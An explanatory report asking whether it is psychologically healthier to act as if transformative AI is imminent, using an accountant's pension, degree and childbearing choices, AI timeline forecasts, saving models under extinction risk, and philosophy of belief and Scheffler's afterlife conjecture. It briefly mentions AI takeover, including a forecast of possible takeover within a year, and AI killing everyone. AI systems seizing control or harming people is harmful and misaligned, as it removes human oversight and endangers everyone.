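# Whether it is psychologically healthier to act as if transformative AI is imminent

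## What the question asks

Many people now expect artificial intelligence to change the world radically within a few years, and they have to decide how to live in the meantime. Suppose one of them is a 30-year-old accountant who thinks there is a 50% chance of that change by 2030. Her employer offers a pension that locks her money away until she is nearly 60. She is considering a three-year, part-time master's degree that would use up much of her savings. She and her partner want a child and had planned to wait until she was 34. All three choices assume decades of fairly normal life, which she is not sure she will get. Would it be psychologically healthier for her to live as if the change were imminent, or to plan for a normal future as her parents did?

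The change she has in mind is *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy and daily life at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for good or ill. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how the next few years might go, predicted an impact over the coming decade "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution". An AI that proves famous theorems or writes most of the world's software does not count as transformative until ordinary life changes too.

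A *timeline* is a person's estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. A single year is a poor way to state one. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to their scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their medians, the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance of arrival, were somewhat later. Anyone who read the title as a due date misread it. The accountant's "even odds by 2030" is better than a single date, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining probability falls in the early 2030s and how much falls after she has retired, which matters for her pension.

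*Psychological health* covers low distress, the ability to function (work, look after people, pay the rent) and a sense that life is worthwhile. A person can have one of these without the others. Someone who works every weekend to prevent a catastrophe may find life full of purpose but sleep badly, and someone who has stopped caring may feel calm but leave bills unpaid. Evidence that a way of living lowers anxiety is therefore not enough to show that it is healthier. Worry is also not an illness in itself. Researchers use *AI anxiety* to mean fear or stress about AI's effects, and it is not a psychiatric diagnosis.

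### True, prudent, healthy

People who argue about this tend to confuse three questions. Whether the expectation is true depends on AI, and the accountant's mood is no evidence about it. Whether acting on it is prudent depends on how her choices would help or harm her across all the futures she thinks possible, including those in which she is wrong. Probability alone doesn't settle this, since it can be prudent to insure against a fire that will probably never happen and imprudent to bet a house on a horse that will probably win. Whether acting on it is healthy depends on how living that way affects her, starting now.

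Whether transformative AI is imminent doesn't settle whether acting as if it is would be healthier. In a forum thread from about 2022, *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, one contributor considered giving up a plan to work an ordinary job, save and retire early, because the future looked too short for it. The contributor kept the plan because dropping it would have brought more anxiety and having savings felt better. That is a health reason for saving, and it holds even if nobody ever spends the money. Another contributor had accepted "enormous quality of life hits" to save as much as possible, and now spends more. That could be a good change even if the short timeline turns out to be wrong. These are a few anecdotes from people who chose to answer, so they can't show how common either experience is. They do show why it is a mistake to reason from "it's true" to "live accordingly",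 or from "believing it makes people miserable" to "it must be false".

A person can also use a claim as a premise for planning without believing it, which philosophers call *acceptance*.

### Five ways to live with a short timeline

"Acting as if transformative AI is imminent" could mean booking a holiday or emptying a bank account. Which of these a person does matters more to their psychological health than the forecast does, so this report needs terms to distinguish them.

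*Ordinary planning* means living, saving and training as if decades of roughly normal life lie ahead. The accountant joins the pension, enrols for the degree and waits until 34 to have a child.

*Bringing forward* means doing valued things sooner without depleting money or harming health or relationships. One person in the forum thread wrote, "I asked out my crushes. Worked out well for me."

*Spending down* means using up savings, health or options because one doesn't expect an ordinary future. For example, the accountant cashes in her savings to travel for a year and stops going to the dentist.

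*Emergency work* means putting rest, relationships and other goals on hold to prepare for the change or influence it. She quits to campaign for AI regulation, works seven days a week and tells her partner that the child will have to wait until it is over. A career change alone doesn't count. One contributor to the thread was moving from particle physics to alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend, and a person can do that job in normal working hours.

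*Hedging* means choosing so that no plausible outcome is ruinous, usually by mixing ordinary planning with bringing forward. A young doctor in India described something close to it in the same thread. The doctor thought they would more likely than not die before or during their forties. They ruled out specialist training that would take more than ten years, stayed conservative with money, planned to emigrate, and still intended to marry and have children.

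How a choice is classified depends on its details. A trip to Thailand paid for from this year's salary is bringing forward, while the same trip on a credit card that the traveller never expects to repay is spending down. Having a child at 31 instead of 34 might be bringing forward if the couple can afford it. Putting off having a child indefinitely, until the future looks clearer, can feel cautious, but fertility declines and the option runs out. Anyone who claims that short timelines are good or bad for people should first say which of these they mean.

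### What "imminent" means at the end of 2026

Forecasters often give dates for different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates the time until an AI system has some capability from the time until it affects the physical world, the time until human decisions can no longer change the course of events, and the time until everyone is dead. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims: AI will soon automate the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world shortly after they arrive. The accountant's pension depends mainly on the third claim. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, points out that many people expect the AI itself early but the transformation late. They can sound as if they agree with her when they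 don't.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has one of the shortest published timelines, which it revised on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on its AIs alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AIs. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, including accountancy, will arrive before 2028.

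Their biggest piece of evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model. This big update rests largely on one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The group also published in a hurry and warned that its modelling might contain errors. But other methods gave similar dates. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work is automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating self-reported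 productivity gains gave mid-2028.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has forecast an easier milestone, "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In an interview, he put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which could match exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

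The best slower forecasts are consistent with AI improving fast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research work. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours for the leading models at the start of September. OpenAI's internal estimate was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. Naam had already calculated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the loop in which AI improves AI would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

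That is a serious objection to the AI Futures Project's dates, but it has a gap. Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, while METR's estimate came from inside Anthropic, which has released less. If Anthropic is well ahead of the other two, both sides could be right about the companies they looked at. The recent record also favours those who expect fast progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

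Todd was scoring AI's capabilities, but the accountant needs to know how AI will affect her life, and there the case for slower change is stronger. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) agree that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but call growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is more reasonable, which would still be enormous by recent standards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey from early 2026 whose respondents included 69 leading economists and 52 AI industry and policy experts. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of just 2.5% a year. The same institute found that about 80% of each group it asked expected the end of 2030 to look much like 2026, according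 to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Economists pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show up in measured productivity.

Even odds that AI will transform daily life by 2030 is a bold forecast, because transformative AI would have to be built and then spread very fast, but it isn't a foolish one. At the end of 2026, "imminent" can reasonably mean a substantial chance within a few years, but not a specific date.

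Forecasts also change. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 by the end of 2022, though for somewhat different milestones, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By August 2026 Kokotajlo was giving even odds to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and three months later expected one in 2027. Someone who reorganized their life around each revision would have had to do so repeatedly. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 a little under one half, writes that a good plan cannot need more time than that, and must either still work or have a fallback if 2027 passes uneventfully. The remark is about plans for society, but it applies well enough to a household's plans.

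### Imminent extinction, unemployment or abundance

Suppose the accountant is right about the date. She still doesn't know what is arriving, and the possibilities call for opposite preparations.

In the worst case, AI kills everyone. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. If AI does kill everyone, the pension is worthless and the degree is worth only the enjoyment she gets from it. There is a strong case for bringing her plans forward, and a case for emergency work if her effort could change the odds. Whether to have a child is a harder question. The Indian doctor in the forum thread thought any children would probably die before growing up, but judged that a short life would still be worth living. Many would-be parents would conclude the opposite from the same forecast.

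Mass unemployment makes savings more valuable. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030. In the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, so more of the new wealth goes to people who own assets. An accountant in that world would want investments, few debts and some accessible cash, which a locked pension does not provide. She would also want to think hard about which occupation the degree leads to.

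If AI brings abundance, she may not need her savings, but her health becomes more valuable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters linked rapid progress to a 10-year jump in life expectancy and a doubling of growth in advanced economies. Someone who expects that has good reason to keep seeing the dentist. But many of the forecasters doubted that these gains would change how satisfied people feel, which is a reason not to put off living until the abundance comes.

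AI may also develop more slowly or change less than she expects, in which case she will want the pension at 65. How far she should shift from saving to spending depends on how large and how near each of these risks is. But using up her savings would be ruinous in the mass unemployment and ordinary futures, and neglecting her health would be a mistake in all four futures except extinction.

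## What a planning model recommends

Anyone who saves for retirement may die before reaching it. Economists have long accounted for this kind of risk by *discounting*, which means giving a future benefit less weight than a present one. If the accountant has a 1% chance of dying in any given year, something she will enjoy next year counts for 99% as much as the same thing today, and something she will enjoy the year after counts for 99% of that. The same calculation can include the risk of an AI catastrophe.

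### Two ways to miss the future

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, separate two risks. Call the yearly chance of her own death *m* and the yearly chance of human extinction *M*. To enjoy anything next year she has to escape both, so for a selfish person next year's weight is

(1 − *m*)(1 − *M*)

and the weight on year *t* is that number raised to the power *t*. Suppose *m* is 0.1% and stays there. Without any extinction risk, a benefit 30 years away keeps 97% of its weight. Add an extinction risk of 2% a year and it keeps 53%.

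A selfish person has no reason to care which of the two risks kills her, but a parent does. If the accountant values her children's lives as much as her own, her savings still matter after she dies, because her children inherit them. Growiec and Prettner represent this with a family line whose birth rate is *b*, which changes the yearly weight to (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*)(1 + *b*). When births exactly replace deaths, *m* and *b* cancel and only 1 − *M* is left. Extinction kills the heirs too, so having more children doesn't protect against it. If the model is right, news of a higher extinction risk should make a devoted parent more impatient than news of an equal rise in her own risk of dying from other causes.

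The formula uses her belief about each risk. She can look up *m* in a life table, but no such table exists for *M*. Few people discount the future this neatly anyway. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis in which the average adult discounted the future by about 33% a year in experiments, while models of whole economies typically use about 5%.

### Does more danger mean less prevention?

The paradox in their title is that acknowledging extinction risk lowers the incentive to prevent it. Prevention takes resources now and brings benefits later. Someone who thinks *M* is high gives those later benefits little weight, and so has less reason to invest in prevention. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception: people who believe a particular measure will work can support it and lower their estimate of *M* at the same time.

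That is a very large exception, since hardly anyone campaigns for a measure they expect to fail. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that spending reduces the risk from the start and gets nearly the opposite answer. The amount worth spending, relative to consumption, is the product of three numbers: how far the risk falls when spending rises, how big the risk is, and how much the rest of a life is worth. Jones's cautious starting values are 0.01, 1% and 180 years' worth of consumption, which multiply to 1.8%. In most of the scenarios Jones tried, society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on prevention, even if it places no value on future generations. In this model, a bigger danger justifies more spending. One reason the two papers disagree is that Growiec and Prettner assume a danger that never goes away, while Jones assumes a one-time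 danger, after which survivors live out the rest of their lives.

Jones's calculation, though, is for a whole society. Suppose the accountant quits her job to campaign and thereby cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion. At Jones's figure of $10 million per life, that reduction is worth one cent to her, but across eight billion people it saves eight lives in expectation. A selfish planning model therefore gives her almost no reason to take up emergency work, while a model that counts other people may give her a strong one. The forum post *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* concludes that funders should spend faster on safety research if they expect human-level AI sooner. That result is about how quickly to spend a stock of capital, whereas a person's capacity for work recovers only with rest, so it doesn't carry over directly to her evenings and weekends.

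### A two-period example

Knowing how much weight the future gets, she still has to decide how much to save. Suppose her life has two periods, now and later. She earns all her income now and savings pay no interest. Let *p* be the chance of an ordinary future, and assume for the moment that the alternative is extinction. She chooses her savings to maximise

ln(spending now) + *p* × ln(spending later).

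The logarithm (ln) builds in the idea that an extra dollar matters more to someone who has few. If she saves a share *s* of her income, she gets ln(1 − *s*) + *p* ln(*s*). At the best *s*, moving one more dollar from now to later would gain exactly as much as it loses, which means 1/(1 − *s*) = *p*/*s*. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = *p*/(1 + *p*).

If an ordinary future is certain, she saves 50%. At *p* = 0.5 she saves 33%, and at *p* = 0.2 she saves 17%. The comparison between these rates is useful, but the rates themselves aren't recommended pension contributions, because real people earn for decades and their savings earn interest. In the model, someone who gives an ordinary future even odds saves two-thirds as much as someone who is certain of it, rather than half as much, because the less she has saved, the more each dollar is worth to her later.

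Saving never falls to zero in this example because the model assumes logarithmic utility, which makes reaching old age with nothing infinitely bad. But most people in rich countries would have a state pension or some family help. If that support is worth 20% of her present income, the best shares become 40%, 20% and zero. So the model's proof that people should keep saving whatever they believe about AI applies only to those with nothing to fall back on.

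The example also leaves out futures that AI transforms but where money still matters, such as one with mass unemployment. Call the chance of those *q*. If savings are as useful there as in an ordinary future, the best share is

(*p* + *q*)/(1 + *p* + *q*).

That leaves the chance that savings become worthless, which could happen through extinction or through an abundance so great that nobody needs money. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) calls these outcomes "doom" and "bliss" and treats them as a single event, because an extra dollar adds nothing in either.

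Suppose the accountant thinks that by the time she retires there is a 30% chance of an ordinary world, a 40% chance of a transformed one where savings matter, and a 30% chance of doom or bliss. She should save 41%, not far below the 50% of someone who has never heard of AI, even though she thinks an ordinary future is unlikely. If she counted only the ordinary future, she would save 23%. The answer is also fairly stable, so she doesn't need to redo her finances every time someone publishes a new timeline. If a frightening forecast moves ten percentage points from a future where savings matter to doom, her share drops to 37.5%.

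### Whether the danger passes

People often state their fears as a chance of doom by some date, such as even odds within ten years. To use that in a plan, they have to convert it into a *hazard rate*, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard is the same every year, the chance of surviving all ten years is (1 − hazard)¹⁰. Setting that equal to 0.5 gives a hazard of about 6.7% a year.

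The forecast covers only ten years, and her pension is 30 years away. Leaving out ordinary causes of death, her chance of reaching year 30 is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, if the 6.7% hazard continues, and 50% if the danger ends after year ten. Under the two-period formula, she saves 11% in the first case and 33% in the second, so two people who agree about the next decade can still differ threefold in how much they think she should save.

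The value of the degree depends less on whether the hazard continues after year ten. After three years of study she has 27 years in which to use it, and she can expect about 10 of them if the hazard continues, or between 14 and 15 if it passes. Waiting from 30 to 34 to have a child carries a 24% chance that doom comes first in both cases, because they differ only after year ten. The longer she must wait for a benefit, the more her decision depends on what she expects to happen after the dangerous period.

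Either pattern could be right for AI. Jones's single danger fits the idea that humanity is in a "time of perils" and will be much safer if it survives. But each new generation of AI systems might bring its own risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an earlier paper by Growiec and Prettner, includes a scenario in which the hazard keeps rising as AI makes the economy grow, and extinction is eventually certain. People who quote a chance of doom rarely say which pattern they mean.

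Another easy mistake is to use the probability of transformative AI in this calculation instead of the probability of extinction. The accountant gives even odds to transformative AI by 2030. If she thinks one in five such transformations would kill everyone, her probability of extinction from AI by 2030 is 10%. Someone who treats a timeline for transformative AI as a death date will save far too little, given their own beliefs.

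### When expecting AI means saving more

In the cases discussed so far, expecting AI meant saving less or about the same, but in the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), it means saving much more. In this model, transformative AI replaces all human workers, and their former wages go to whoever controls the AI. How much a household controls depends on its wealth when the AI arrives. In the baseline case, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour. A dollar saved beforehand therefore earns its normal return and also buys a claim on those wages.

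Households that compete for AI labour start by saving around 80% of output, which Maresca calls "admittedly extreme". When Maresca removes this competition and keeps everything else the same, households run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be far richer later. So the same belief about AI can lead people to save heavily or to spend, depending on who they think will own it.

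Several assumptions push the number up. Economic growth jumps to 30% a year, far more than the economists Moll and Imas expect. The model leaves out extinction. The supply of AI labour is also fixed, so households compete for shares of a constant total. Since they all start with equal wealth and save the same amount, their shares stay equal and their sacrifice gains them nothing, which Maresca compares to a prisoner's dilemma. In reality, savings also pay for data centres, so some of that sacrifice would increase output. But a household can't escape the dilemma by opting out alone, because it would end up with a smaller share.

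A later paper by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion about interest rates. In its model the safe rate falls to nearly zero, whereas one-year rates rise to 10–16% in the first model. But people who live on wages and can't invest in risky assets save more in Maresca's model too, "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", according to a passage quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. The models' agreement about saving matters more to someone who lives on a salary than their disagreement about rates.

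*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a milder case, in which an AI breakthrough raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, leaving it 25% worse off. Shares in listed AI companies pay out well in that case, so they work as partial insurance. They can't be full insurance because much of the gain goes to founders and private investors whose stakes ordinary people can't buy. This insurance is also worth less when extinction is more likely.

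The accountant can't use bond prices to set *p*, because expecting transformative AI could either raise interest rates or keep them low. If most investors expected doom or bliss, they would want to spend now, and borrowers would have to offer them high rates. On that reasoning, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low 30- to 50-year rates that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on US government bonds fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In their model, that means investors came to expect less growth, a lower chance of doom or bliss, or both. But Maresca's second paper shows that expecting transformative AI could itself keep rates low.

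### The cost of each mistake

Since she can't be sure of her probabilities, she should look at what happens if she is wrong. Using the two-period example without the state pension, the table compares each choice with the one she would have made had she known the future. The first column of losses applies if she has only one period, and shows the share of possible spending she gave up. The second applies if she has both, and shows the cut in spending in both periods that would have hurt as much as her mistake.

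| Share saved | Loss if "later" never comes | Loss if an ordinary future comes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 33% | 33% | 6% |
| 17% | 17% | 25% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first step away from ordinary planning does little harm. Cutting saving from 50% to 33% lets her spend a third more now and leaves her 6% worse off if the future turns out to be ordinary. Cutting it to 17% raises her present spending by another quarter, but increases that loss to 25%. Saving nothing adds another fifth, but leaves her with nothing for later if the future is ordinary. This pattern of losses is the best argument for hedging, and it doesn't depend on getting *p* exactly right.

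The two mistakes also last for different lengths of time. If she saves for a pension and extinction comes first, the holidays she didn't take are a real loss, but that loss ends when she dies. If she spends her savings and extinction doesn't come, she may be poor for decades.

Both mistakes look worse in the table than they usually are, because saving appears in it as a single decision made once. If she pays 10% of her salary into the pension for four years and then the world ends, she has given up about five months' pay. If she instead pauses her contributions for four years and nothing happens, she still has 26 years left to work. She can catch up by paying in about 13% instead of 10%, assuming her investments grow by 5% a year after inflation. She would also lose any employer contributions for those years, which could make the pause a bad deal, but she could recover from it much more easily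 than from an emptied account and a large debt.

A choice that the accountant can undo is worth more when better information is coming, and by 2030 she will know much more about whether her forecast was right. Jones cites a similar result for whole societies. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman found that when a transformative technology can do irreversible harm, it can be best to delay adopting it. For the accountant, the same reasoning favours savings she can reach over savings she can't, unless the locked account pays enough extra to compensate. It also favours a degree that she can pay for one year at a time and leave early with a lesser qualification. Neither having a child nor waiting is fully reversible, so "keep your options open" doesn't settle which she should choose.

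### Dread, relief and exhaustion

All of these models measure how well a person's life goes by what they spend. Two people with the same income, savings and beliefs get the same score, even if one of them lies awake every night. The formula treats doom and bliss the same, though nobody would find them equally pleasant to look forward to. Elon Musk, who has said that saving for retirement won't matter, also warned that even a world where nobody needs to work could bring a deeper crisis of meaning, as Fortune (2026) reported.

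Feelings could change the answer because they begin right away. A pension pays out in 30 years, and only if she lives that long, but the relief of having one starts this month. She gets that relief even in a future that ends in 2030, so discounting barely reduces it. The forum contributor who kept saving because stopping would have made them more anxious was counting a benefit that the formula leaves out. But if saving has become a joyless race to be rich before AI arrives, the strain also starts this month and counts against saving.

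Exhaustion is the most serious omission for anyone considering emergency work, because these models count money as the only cost of effort. They give a plan to work seven days a week until 2030 the same value whether she can keep it up or burns out in 2028. If the forecast then slips to 2033, the formula doesn't account for her having no strength left for the extra three years.

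## Philosophical arguments about living with an expected end

If the relief of having a pension is a reason for the accountant to save, the relief of believing she will live to draw it might be a reason to believe that she will. She would sleep better if she stopped believing that AI could upend her life by 2030, and her calculations about saving give her no reason not to.

### Whether feeling better is a reason to believe

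The American philosopher and psychologist William James gave the best-known defence of believing beyond the evidence in his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*. He argued that people may do this only when evidence can't settle the question and the choice is live (both answers seem possible to the person), forced (there is no way to stay neutral) and momentous. He was thinking mainly of religious faith. Elsewhere he described a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap, and who is more likely to make it if he believes he can.

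James was answering the mathematician W. K. Clifford. In Clifford's essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), a shipowner has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them and sends it to sea full of emigrants. It sinks. Clifford held that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his confidence. The standard objection to James, which philosophers call *evidentialist*, is similarly that the comfort a belief brings is a reason to want the belief but not evidence that it is true.

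The accountant's case doesn't meet James's conditions for believing something without sufficient evidence. There is evidence about when AI will transform the world, though it leaves the date very uncertain. She also doesn't have to choose between believing that the change is imminent and believing that it isn't, since she can believe that the odds are even. And her confidence won't delay AI. Her beliefs about herself are more like the climber's, because believing that she could cope with losing her profession may well help her cope.

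In *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines people who have stopped caring about their activities because they know that humanity is about to end. An all-powerful being offers either to restore humanity's future or to give them a drug that makes them falsely believe in one. Scheffler expects that people wouldn't consider the two offers equally good. The drug would make them care again, but they would be mistaken to care.

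Still, the comfort would be real, and *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) offers a way to weigh it against the harm of a mistaken belief. The paper assumes that people enjoy good things in advance, so a hopeful belief makes them happier today but also distorts their decisions, which leaves them worse off later. The best belief in this model is the one that gives the highest average happiness over a lifetime. It is usually slightly too optimistic, because someone who is already making the best choice loses almost nothing by moving slightly away from it, while even a small increase in hope brings noticeable pleasure.

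In the two-period saving example, a small error in her beliefs does little harm. Suppose the true chance of an ordinary future is 50% and the only alternative is extinction, so that she should save 33%. If she believes the chance is 60%, she saves 37.5%, which, judged by the true odds, is as bad for her as a 0.6% cut in her present spending. If she believes it is 90%, she saves 47%, which is as bad as a cut of nearly 6%, so an error four times as large does about ten times the harm.

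That argument is a good reason not to worry about a little optimism, but it can't work as advice. Brunnermeier and Parker treat the bias as hard-wired, and the people in their model don't know they have it. Real people may also be biased in this way without choosing to be, as many at risk of an inherited disease seem to be. But someone who raises her estimate from 50% to 60% because it feels better knows why she added the ten points. The effect on her saving also depends on what she is hopeful about. Hoping for an ordinary old age makes her save more. Brunnermeier and Parker's savers are too hopeful about their future income, so they save too little, and someone who looks forward to AI-made abundance could make the same mistake.

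### Planning for a future one doubts

A person can plan for imminent transformative AI without believing that it is imminent. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, which people can't switch on at will. They can choose to accept a claim as a premise, however, because acceptance is a policy. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), Michael Bratman argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. He distinguishes this from pretence and from supposing something for the sake of argument.

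An accountant can work from an assumption she doubts without deceiving anyone. Companies normally prepare their accounts on the assumption that they are a "going concern", meaning they will stay in business for the foreseeable future. She can use that assumption even for a company she thinks may well fail, but the accounts must disclose any serious doubt. If the company has no realistic alternative to closing, she must drop the assumption.

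She can treat her own future the same way. When she fills in the pension form, she takes it as given that she will reach retirement. When her partner asks what she really thinks about 2030, she says the odds are even. She isn't deceiving herself as long as she would still give that answer and her doubt still affects the decisions where it matters, such as whether to lock all her savings away. If she starts avoiding news about AI so that the pension feels less absurd, she is behaving like Clifford's shipowner.

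Some philosophers would object even to the honest version, because they hold that people must believe whatever they take for granted in deciding what to do. Muñoz (2017) describes this familiar requirement. But the saver could satisfy it by changing her premise to "saving is a good policy given my odds," which she does believe.

A bigger drawback is that acceptance may bring little emotional benefit. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, pleasure comes from believing that good things are coming. Someone who accepts a premise only to fill out a pension form doesn't get that pleasure, though they can still get the relief of having savings.

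### What happens to projects when nobody comes after

Acceptance might be enough for the accountant to sign a form, but it might not make her care about restoring a river or training younger colleagues if she suspects that nobody will be around to benefit. Scheffler's lectures are about this kind of caring.

Scheffler asks his audience to suppose that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expects that most people would be deeply dismayed and would lose interest in many of their projects, even though they would live just as long. His main example is cancer research, which could lose its appeal because success may be a long way off and because its value lies in helping many people over a long time. Yet researchers now work on cancer cheerfully, knowing that they may die before anyone finds a cure. Scheffler concludes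 that, in this respect, the survival of other people matters more to them than their own.

Some of the dismay might just be horror at the violent deaths of friends and children. To remove that, Scheffler borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, but there will be no next generation. He predicts widespread apathy and despair. His central claim, the "afterlife conjecture", is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. "Afterlife" here means the lives other people lead after one dies. He thinks friendship and relief from severe pain would probably still matter. He is less sure about reading a novel or eating an excellent meal, because people may value these as parts of a whole life, and think of a life as part of a continuing human history.

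As Scheffler acknowledges, all of this is speculation. The philosophers whose replies appear in *Death and the Afterlife*, the book of his lectures, disputed both the prediction and what would follow from it.

Susan Wolf's reply is the most useful for the accountant because it is about how people *should* react. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Death and the Afterlife*, Wolf grants that the news would be disorienting at first but sees no good reason why people shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". They could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". She and Scheffler disagree about Alvy Singer, the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his own death, but Wolf thinks he would still have good reason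 to do it.

Scheffler allows that people who lost confidence in the value of their activities might be mistaken. He finds this implausible for cancer research, and he is surely right that a cure nobody will live to use is worth very little. He is much less certain about intellectual work, where Wolf has the better case. If the accountant would enjoy understanding tax law or the French Revolution, the absence of people in 2100 doesn't obviously spoil that enjoyment.

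Harry Frankfurt makes a similar point in *How the Afterlife Matters*. He argues that people value music, friendship and creative activity partly for their own sake, and he expects people to differ in how they would respond to the end of human life. He thinks that painting a marvellous picture could satisfy the artist even if nobody will be left to admire it thirty days after the artist's death. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, answers that a person can value philosophy without seeing any point in producing more of it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island that the sea will swallow shortly after his death, and doubts that Frankfurt would bother to write a reply to Scheffler. But the island also has no living readers, as Altshuler acknowledges, whereas the accountant has plenty of contemporaries. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, also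 argues that value and meaning might survive both of Scheffler's scenarios.

Seana Shiffrin largely accepts the conjecture but explains the dismay differently. Some valuable things ought to end, so ending can't be the whole problem. According to a reader's notes on her reply, *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), she finds it dispiriting that valuable things would end "for no reason or for bad reasons", and that the practice of valuing anything would end too. She would find human extinction less troubling if another rational species came after us and appreciated what humans had valued. Scheffler suspects that such successors would be some consolation but not as good as people. On Shiffrin's account, someone who fears AI may be grieving partly because valuable things would end for no good reason, and keeping busy with valuable things won't remove that grief.

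The philosopher Mark Johnston objects to Scheffler's view. As IEET, a technology ethics institute, summarises the objection, if the value of each generation's activities depends on the next generation, then life is a Ponzi scheme that needs an endless supply of new people. But there will eventually be a last generation, and if its activities are worthless, so are those of the generation before it, and so on back to the present. Scheffler says that people need humanity to survive only for a healthy and indefinitely long time after them, but he isn't sure they have a reason to set the limit there.

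Altshuler also thinks the comparison with personal death is unfair. People have always known that they will die, and they choose projects to suit a life of normal length, whereas the news about the asteroid arrives when their projects are already under way. Learning that one will die *soon* wrecks projects too. If he is right, people might be able to adapt their projects to a shorter human future. Scheffler doubts this. He thinks people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would lack confidence from the start, though no generation has yet been in that position.

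Even if Scheffler is right about all of this, his scenarios differ from the accountant's situation in a way that matters more than these disputes. The people in his scenarios know that humanity is about to end, whereas she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2030. That risk lowers the expected value of a project that depends on the future by about a tenth, and medical research is already far more likely than that to fail for ordinary reasons. The conjecture is a much bigger problem for someone who is nearly certain of doom.

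The danger also makes projects that help humanity survive more valuable. Scheffler observes that people can do something to help, and he hopes that seeing how much they depend on future generations will motivate them. Masny's *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* (2025) includes the despair of the last generation among the possible reasons to prevent extinction. The accountant could reasonably conclude that she should campaign for AI safety, though this doesn't settle how much of her life the campaign should take up.

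### Lewis on war and the bomb

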